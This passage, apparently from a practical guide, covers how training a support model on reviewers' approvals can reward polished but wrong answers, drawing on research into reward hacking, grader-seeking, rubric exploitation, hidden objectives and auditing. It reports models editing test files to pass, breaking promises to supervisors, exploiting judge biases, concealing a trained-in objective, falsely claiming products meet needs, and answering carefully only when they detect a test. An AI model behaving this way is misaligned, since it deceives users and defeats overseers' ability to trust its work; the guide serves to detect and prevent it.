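where e is the supervisor's error, Pe is the part of that error that the student is able to represent, and A is the error the student would make even with perfect labels. The rest of e disappears in training. In one of their examples, supervisors with the same average squared error, 5, produce a student with an error of 3 in one case and 6 in the other. Two reviewers who each approve 50% of wrong drafts could likewise do very different amounts of harm, if one misses errors at random and the other misses the polished ones.

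They also prove that unlabelled data can't always show which supervisor to trust, and construct two cases in which each supervisor and student gives the same outputs in both, but the best weights are reversed. A few checked answers can supply the missing information. Choosing the best weights for m supervisors requires estimating at most m − 1 unknown quantities, so at most one for two reviewers, however large the student is. The theory covers only students whose predictions depend linearly on the labels, which excludes ordinary fine-tuning of a language model, so it is more useful for explaining the effect than for predicting its size.

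A model's own knowledge may not override misleading verdicts. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested techniques that draw out a model's knowledge using labels for easy questions only, or no labels. None worked reliably when the data had a feature more prominent than truthfulness. In a support team's data, polish could well be such a feature.

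### Deliberately biased training

In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) trained models on deliberately misleading feedback. In one experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned to imitate articles with a political slant. The researchers then asked it to argue opposite sides of the same topics. The original model was even-handed in 82.0% of cases, and the trained model in 49.8%. When each training prompt named the slant of its article, and the test prompt asked for an unbiased answer, the figure was 64.8%. Randomly assigned labels gave 49.4%, so the extra text alone didn't help. Although another language model did the grading, and the original model refused more often than the trained ones, the fall in even-handedness after training on slanted articles is large.

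In their other experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct judged a user's answer to a simple addition problem. Correcting a wrong answer earned 1 point, and agreeing with it earned *s* points, where *s* varied between 0.5 and 1.5. The trained model wrongly agreed at a rate of 47.9%, compared with 47.4% for the original model, so the result does not show that misleading rewards make a model sycophantic. If the values of *s* were evenly spread, agreeing with a wrong answer earned 1 point on average, the same as correcting it, so the basic reward favored neither response.

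That shows why the comparison should include the starting model. The results also depended on the random seed. When the prompts stated how easily the evaluator could be swayed, and the test prompts described a strict evaluator, the average rate fell to 21.6%. However, only six of the nine runs learned to use the description, and the other three stayed sycophantic.

### Whose preferences the model follows

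A model could also write polished drafts because its training has taught it to look for whatever its grader rewards. It would then behave well while the grader rewarded good answers, and change its behaviour when the grader rewarded something else. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research developed a test for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026).

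They fine-tuned a copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as style guides and meeting transcripts. The documents might report that OpenAI's automatic grader rewards one way of building a list in Python, while users prefer another. A second copy trained on documents with the preferences reversed. The documents described only what each party wanted, never how a model behaved. Both copies then wrote code, and the researchers calculated

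gap = R(grader wants f, users want the opposite) − R(grader wants the opposite, users want f)

where R is how often a copy's code has the feature f. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. (Most of the results use log-odds, so that features that are almost always or almost never present can be compared with others.)

The test requires documents that describe conflicting preferences. In early trials, the documents described only one party's preference, and models inferred that the other parties wanted the same thing. A model that adopted the grader's style might then have been trying to please its users. A support team that told its model only what reviewers like would have the same difficulty interpreting the result.

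The researchers checked the method on models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It mostly identified the right party, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. The researchers suspect that its training was too weak to overcome the original model's leanings.

They then tested four stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the gap in favour of the grader grew between the early and late stages. Gaps between users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law changed much less.

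A further test raised the stakes from coding style to honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could finish the task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it did so:

| Stage of training | Documents: grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Documents: grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
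| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 points. At the late stage, documents saying that the company's leadership demanded honesty left the rate of broken promises at 87%, close to the rate before any documents. Documents saying that the grader rewarded honesty nearly eliminated broken promises.

Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained two models that learned to pass coding tests by editing the test files. The average gap in favour of the grader on one feature rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5.

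This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to what it has learned about its grader, but it comes from one training run, mostly on short programming tasks. The researchers had to adjust the documents and training repeatedly before the method worked reliably, so a gap of zero on a new model could simply mean that the model hadn't absorbed the documents. The study also changed what models had read about the grader, while the support team's reviewers change the verdicts themselves. Both the reading and the verdicts could matter if a team's training data included, for example, internal messages about what reviewers like.

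### Fifty-two invented errors

For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, an Anthropic study, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as favouring recipes with chocolate or numbers with needless decimals. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on about 520,000 synthetic documents that presented the errors as findings from an Oxford study and made clear that users didn't share these preferences. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the errors, first by imitating answers that did so and then by reinforcement learning. They removed every imitation example in which any of the other five errors could have applied.

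The table shows how often the model exploited an error when it had the opportunity:

| Stage | The 47 trained errors | The 5 held-out errors |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 23% | 17% |
| After the documents | 21% | 20% |
| After imitation | 33% | 34% |
| After reinforcement learning | 37% | 45% |

The model exploited the held-out errors, for example by ending a discussion of law with advice to call 911 about crimes, even though it had never been rewarded for doing so. After reinforcement learning, it exploited them more often than the errors it had been rewarded for exploiting. Models trained without the documents did this much less. Both parts therefore contributed, since the documents taught the model what the scorer rates highly and reinforcement learning rewarded it for acting on some of that knowledge. Only five errors were held out, but two other ways of dividing the 52 errors gave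 similar results.

The support team should therefore also leave some surface patterns out of training, so that it can test for them afterward. If the polish copy is trained on greetings and numbered lists, the engineer can check whether it also uses more exclamation marks or agrees more often with mistaken customers. An increase in either would show that it has learned something broader than the two habits it was trained on.

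The researchers had also trained the model to conceal its behaviour. They then asked four teams, who knew nothing about the training, to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams had access to the training data and succeeded, after 1.5, 10 and 31 hours of work in total. The fourth could only talk to the model, and failed after more than 70 hours.

The successful teams all found the synthetic documents, which made up one in 10,000 sequences in the general training data they received. The fastest team used a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into recognisable features, although the researchers later found that an ordinary search by meaning would also have found the documents. This is a reason to keep the training records and search them rather than question the model. But these documents described the fault explicitly, and real reviewers' records won't include a statement that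 the reviewers overlook deletion periods.

*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta et al., 2025) repeated the training with Llama 3.3 70B. DPO made the model exploit held-out errors as well as trained ones, but imitation alone did not. In the original study, exploitation of the held-out errors rose from 20% to 34% after imitation alone. The reason for the disagreement isn't clear, because the two studies used different models and training data. A team should run its test with the same training method it uses every month.

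Questioning the replicated model was even less productive. After being trained to conceal its secret, it almost never mentioned reward models' errors, even when an automated questioner knew the secret. An existing tool for reading the model's internal activity did find one feature that was active when the model exploited many of the errors. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't hold another auditing contest, so they don't know whether this feature would have led auditors to the secret.

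### When the test itself misleads

The engineer trained the polish copy to prefer polish, so it shows that the model can learn this preference, not that the model in service has learned it. Only the reviewers' copy contains information about the reviewers, and the engineer chose the drafts they compared. Every conflict pair contains a polished error, while ordinary work might contain one in 25 drafts, as in the earlier example. The test therefore shows what the reviewers prefer in hard cases, but the team still has to count how often those cases arise.

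The mix of cases can also change what the model learns. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) examines supervisors that learned from data with a misleading regularity, such as photographs in which cows usually stand in pastures and camels in deserts. In their theory, a stronger student that learns from enough of the supervisor's labels always improves on the supervisor if exceptions, such as a cow in a desert, are equally common in the supervisor's data and the student's. The improvement shrinks as the difference between the two proportions grows, and it can disappear. Experiments on several image datasets supported this. A test set in which half the pairs are conflict pairs could therefore make the reviewers' influence look worse than it is in ordinary work. The engineer can check by training another copy on the usual mix.

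A planted bias is also more consistent than a natural one. Real reviewers may like greetings in refund replies, brevity in menu instructions and confidence only on some days. A model might find that mixture harder to learn than a rule that polish always wins, so the test could overstate the problem. But "Weak-to-Strong Generalization", a 2023 OpenAI paper, warns that future models may imitate human errors more easily than its student models imitated those of weaker models, because models learn from so much human writing. If so, planting errors written by a language model could understate the problem. Wrong drafts that reviewers actually approved would make the test more realistic.

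Some models recognise such tests. Højmark and colleagues quote one that sided with users because, it reasoned, graders would reward this. They also report that GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote in the style users preferred. A support model could likewise answer carefully only when a question looks planted. Held-out questions in customers' own words, with their typing errors and irrelevant details, are harder to recognise as tests. Reviewers can also spot planted drafts, and will probably check more carefully once they do.

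The engineer must never deploy these copies or the shuffled ones, especially the polish copy, which has been trained to favor confident errors. The engineer also has to keep the copies' answers, the planted drafts and the reviewers' verdicts on those drafts out of later training, since reused answers helped OpenAI's goblins spread. If the planted drafts get into the support team's ordinary records, next month's training run will treat each polished "60 days" that a reviewer chose as an approved answer.

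## Changing the loop so that accuracy is rewarded

If the test copies show that the reviewers' verdicts reward polish, the engineer can make the training adjustments described earlier, such as adding counter-examples, penalising agreement with mistaken customers, keeping verdicts from earlier rounds or restarting from the original model. But these adjustments don't find the wrong drafts that reviewers have approved. To find those, the team needs better information about accuracy, and most ways of getting it take reviewers' time.

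### Asking about facts and tone separately

An approval is a single verdict on the whole draft. A simple change is to ask the reviewer whether the content is correct and, separately, whether the draft reads well. The engineer can then train for tone using only drafts whose facts are right.

Asking reviewers to rate accuracy separately from overall quality is only a partial remedy, because people tend to base both ratings on the same impression. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), one group of annotators marked specific types of error and another rated overall quality. Factual errors had too little effect on the overall ratings. But in an experiment that varied how assertive the answers sounded, assertiveness also strongly biased the judgments of factuality.

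Psychologists call this the halo effect. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (2024) recommends splitting an answer into single facts and checking each one. It also found that 9 of 19 papers sampled from leading medical journals measured factual correctness with impression-based rating scales.

The review form should therefore include a question that reviewers can't answer from a general impression. Instead of "Is this correct?", it could ask "How many days does the policy allow?", and the software could compare the reviewer's number with the draft's. At one minute per draft, reviewing 2,000 drafts a month this way would take about 33 hours, so the team might ask such questions only about drafts that contain a date or a figure.

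### Rubrics and how models exploit them

A rubric turns separate questions into a reward. It is a list of criteria, each with a weight w. A judge, usually a language model, gives each criterion a mark s of 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not, and the reward is

R = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that checking an answer against a known solution is the special case with only one criterion.

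Suppose the correct refund period has a weight of 2, while a greeting, a numbered list and a friendly closing have a weight of 1 each. A polished draft with the wrong refund period scores 3/5, and a plain draft with the correct one scores 2/5. The correct draft scores higher only if the refund period's weight is more than 3. Giving every draft with a wrong fact a reward of zero would be safer still, if the judge can recognise wrong facts.

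*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) found that judges used in training often mark criteria as met when other models disagree. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, using either a weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models that weren't used in training marked the same answers. At regular intervals, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated the share, by weight, that all three outside models rejected. With the weaker judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%.

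The judges made the same kinds of mistake throughout. They accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for something the answer merely implied, or accepted the right general topic in place of the precise claim.

A stronger judge didn't solve the whole problem. In the medical run with the stronger judge, the outside models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but without it they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

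The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Less than 9% rewarded them for being verifiably correct or for leaving something out. A model can meet the first kind of criterion by writing more, and the trained model's answers did become longer, with more false claims. This evidence is correlational, each set-up had only one training run, and all the judges were models. Still, it suggests that the support team's rubric should give a lot of weight to criteria such as "gives no figure that contradicts the policy".

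Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted a bias in the judge to study how a model learns to exploit it. They added 0.5 to the reward whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as a particular word or self-praise, and also recorded the reward without this bonus. In six of eight set-ups, the model learned to exploit the bonus, after between 68 and 478 training steps. The full reward then kept rising while the reward without the bonus stalled or fell. On a medical test, ordinary rubric training raised the model's score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

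The model found the judge's bias sooner when the feature the judge favoured tended to appear in good answers early in training. The support team's polished drafts are usually correct, so a judge that favours polish would be easy to exploit.

The team doesn't need a judge for facts that a program can check. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work that used exact checks for questions with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended ones. The combination did better than either method alone. A script could check refund and deletion periods, leaving the rubric for explanations and tone.

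### Waiting for the consequences

A customer who rates a reply straight away is partly rating what they expect to happen next, and the reply itself can raise those expectations. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether models learn better behaviour from ratings that people give once they know the outcome.

Their main experiment simulated a shop. A chatbot could see the features and prices of three products. The customer, who could not see them, had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. Another language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, decided what to buy and chose which of two conversations it preferred. In one version it judged immediately, and in the other it first learned whether the product met the requirement. The researchers collected 10,000 training comparisons for each task.

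When the chatbot was trained on immediate feedback, its satisfaction ratings rose while the customers' real benefit fell below zero. In one example, it claimed that two of three televisions had 8K resolution, when none did. When trained on hindsight feedback, it truthfully said that none of them had 8K resolution.

The researchers then had 200 people each shop with one of two versions of Llama-3-8B. They scored each person's benefit as −1 for buying a product that didn't meet the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, the score was the lowest price among suitable products divided by the price paid.

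| Average result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the customer | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

A company that asked for ratings only at the end of the chat would have seen almost no difference between these models. This is strong evidence for asking later, although asking later was easy in this experiment because the outcome was clear and arrived within minutes, and a language model supplied all the training feedback.

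The support team would have to wait much longer. A customer given the wrong deletion period may not notice until day 45. If the engineer waits that long for every case, the records from the end of January won't be ready until mid-March and will first be used in the April training run. By then the policy may have changed. A company that retrains every five hours would also have to train on much older records.

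Later events can be misleading too. He and colleagues checked whether AI-written code needed more repairs afterwards. Within seven days of an AI-labelled change, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix than after other changes. But the author was also about 5 points more likely to submit a new feature, which defects shouldn't cause. The 0.3-point difference between the two increases was well within chance. The support team should likewise compare complaints about a reply with the same customers' messages about unrelated matters.

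Liang's team avoids the wait by having a model simulate the outcome. The simulator may be wrong, but if it isn't given the chatbot's answer, the chatbot can't improve its rating by misleading it. For a deletion period, the simulator would need the policy and the date the account closed, so it would in effect be an automatic accuracy check.

### Planting errors for reviewers

Airports measure their security officers' attention with threat image projection, which adds a prerecorded image of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag and records whether the officer reports it. It is a regulated part of cabin baggage screening in the United Kingdom. QinetiQ, which manages the images, has supported the programme for more than 20 years, according to its *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*.

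Planted threats can also show when attention slips. In a study described in a 2018 newsletter from the Swiss research centre CASRA, officers under a high workload began to miss more threats after ten minutes. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* reports that the EU lets officers screen for only 20 minutes at a time, but that little is known about how performance changes over time. A support team could check whether its reviewers approve more planted errors late in a shift.

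Suppose the engineer adds 100 drafts with known errors to the month's 2,000, and reviewers approve 50 of them. The false approval rate is 50%, with a 95% margin of error of about plus or minus 10 percentage points. The software has to stop these drafts from reaching customers, and it can show reviewers each error right after their verdict. The engineer should also add some correct but plain drafts, because otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

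Each of the six reviewers would see only about 17 planted errors, giving a margin of error of about 24 percentage points, which is far too wide to compare individuals. For airport screeners, *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* similarly recommends combining data until the sample is large enough, and using a large library of threats that resemble real ones.

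A test of AI reviewers can have too few cases to show that one method is better than another. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026) compared ways of running an AI code reviewer on eight cases with planted defects. Even if one method won five cases and lost none, the difference would not reach the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.0625).

A library made only from errors that reviewers have already corrected would probably make the team look better than it is. Errors that came to light later, through complaints or audits, are more useful. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested AI reviewers on real bugs from the history of software projects. On public projects, the best AI reviewer identified 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught during the original review, but only 64.2% of those that people had found later. The AI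 reviewers also did much worse on one company's private code, so a good score on public material may not carry over to a team's own work.

Such a test costs little to run on an automated reviewer. Shen and colleagues paid $23.30 for the 270 reviews by their most expensive model. Labeling the patches correctly takes more effort. When they rechecked their 90 patches, they changed 11 labels, and eight patches they had counted as wrong turned out to be correct.

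If reviewers miss many planted errors, giving them an AI's comments to start from may not help them catch the serious ones. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 professional developers reviewed programs with or without such comments. Those who had them concentrated on the places the AI had pointed out, and found a larger number of minor problems but no additional serious ones. Showing the AI's comments only after the reviewer has given a first verdict might keep the comments from narrowing the reviewer's search.

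### Auditing a random sample

Planted errors measure what reviewers miss, but not how many ordinary drafts are wrong. To find that out, someone has to take a random sample of all drafts, including ignored ones, and check each one thoroughly against the customer's account and the written policy.

Suppose the model has improved and 10% of its drafts are now wrong. If the team audits 400 drafts, the 95% margin is

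1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 / 400) = 0.029

or about 3 percentage points, so the estimate will usually fall between 7% and 13%. At ten minutes a draft, the audit takes 67 hours, or about 11 for each reviewer. Halving the margin would take 1,600 audits.

The margin is wider when the team compares two audits. Accuracy fell 8 points between January and June, from 82% to 74%, which is more than the 5.7-point margin, so the drop is unlikely to be chance. A 3-point drop in a single month could easily be chance.

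The team may check some kinds of draft more often than others. Ignored drafts deserve extra attention because the team knows least about them. To keep the overall estimate unbiased, the engineer weights each audited draft by the inverse of its chance of being checked. If the team checks one in 11 approved drafts, each checked draft counts as 11.

| Verdict | Drafts | Checked | Weight | Found wrong | Estimated wrong |
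|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 1,100 | 100 | 11 | 5 | 55 |
| Rewritten | 500 | 100 | 5 | 11 | 55 |
| Ignored | 400 | 200 | 2 | 45 | 90 |
| Total | 2,000 | 400 | | 61 | 200 |

The weighted error rate is 200/2,000, or 10%, whereas without the weights it would appear to be 61/400, or 15%. The overall margin of error is still about 3 points, and the estimate for ignored drafts is much more precise than a simple random sample of 400 would give. The audit also estimates the false approval rate on real errors at 55/200, or 28%, though this figure depends heavily on only five wrong drafts found among the audited approvals.

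The weights work only if the team chooses drafts at random with known probabilities. A draft that someone checks because it looked suspicious has no known probability of being chosen, so it doesn't belong in the estimate. An auditor who wrongly marks a single approved draft also moves the estimate by 11 drafts.

The results can also improve the training data. In this example, 155 of the 200 ignored drafts that were audited were correct. The engineer can train on those 155 as good answers instead of guessing what the reviewers' silence meant.

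### An accuracy measure outside the loop

Once audit results enter the training data, the model can fit the auditors' habits too. The team therefore needs one accuracy measure that it never trains on, such as a blind audit of answers to a fixed set of questions.

The engineer shouldn't use this measure to pick the best of several candidate models either. If ten candidates are all 82% accurate and the team audits 400 answers from each, the best will score about 85% on average by luck alone, and the team will think it has made progress. Bonuses tied to the measure would put pressure on the people running the audit. The team can still stop a release when the measure falls clearly, because that doesn't reward anyone for pushing it up.

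In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tracked two scores worth plotting, one from the judge used in training and one from a stronger judge that played no part in it. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, both judges scored the model's answers to a separate set of questions. Both scores rose until about step 240, when the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2%. The training judge's score kept rising to 72%, while the stronger judge's averaged 28.2% over the last 200 of the 600 steps.

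The large gap between the scores isn't enough to show a problem, because one judge may be stricter. But a constant difference in strictness can't explain one score falling while the other rises, so the support team should plot approval and accuracy together every round and look for when this starts.

The stronger judge cost 20 times as much per token, so the researchers could afford to use it for occasional checks but not for training. They also tried to reduce the problem by ignoring a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, so that no single trick earned a reward every time. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by 16.4 points from its peak when they ignored half the criteria, and by 21.5 points when they used all of them. The method is cheap and helps somewhat, but it doesn't remove the need for an outside measure.

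Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that doesn't require a second judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then calculated the probability the model assigned to those answers once the rubric was removed. This probability rises as the model learns the rubric's criteria. During training, it correlated with the outside models' scores at 0.91 to 0.97. However, the outside models used the same rubric, so the method may give no warning about false statements that the rubric doesn't cover.

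### The EU's rule on feedback loops

The European Union's AI Act will require developers of some systems to control these loops. Paragraph 4 of its article on accuracy, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Their developers must eliminate the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's later inputs, or reduce it as far as possible. They must also take appropriate measures against any loops that remain.

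The rule doesn't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III. These include AI for employment, education and credit assessment, and the previous date was 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. Systems already in use by then are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

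A model that drafts replies about bookkeeping software probably isn't high-risk, but one that screens job applicants and learns from recruiters' approvals could be. Article 15 doesn't specify whether retraining once a month counts as continuing to learn, or whether favoring polished writing makes a model's outputs "biased". *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in the article's robustness provisions.

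The article requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy throughout a system's life but sets no minimum. Developers must state in the instructions for use what the level is and how they measured it. A company that has recorded only its reviewers' approvals would have no accuracy figure to give.
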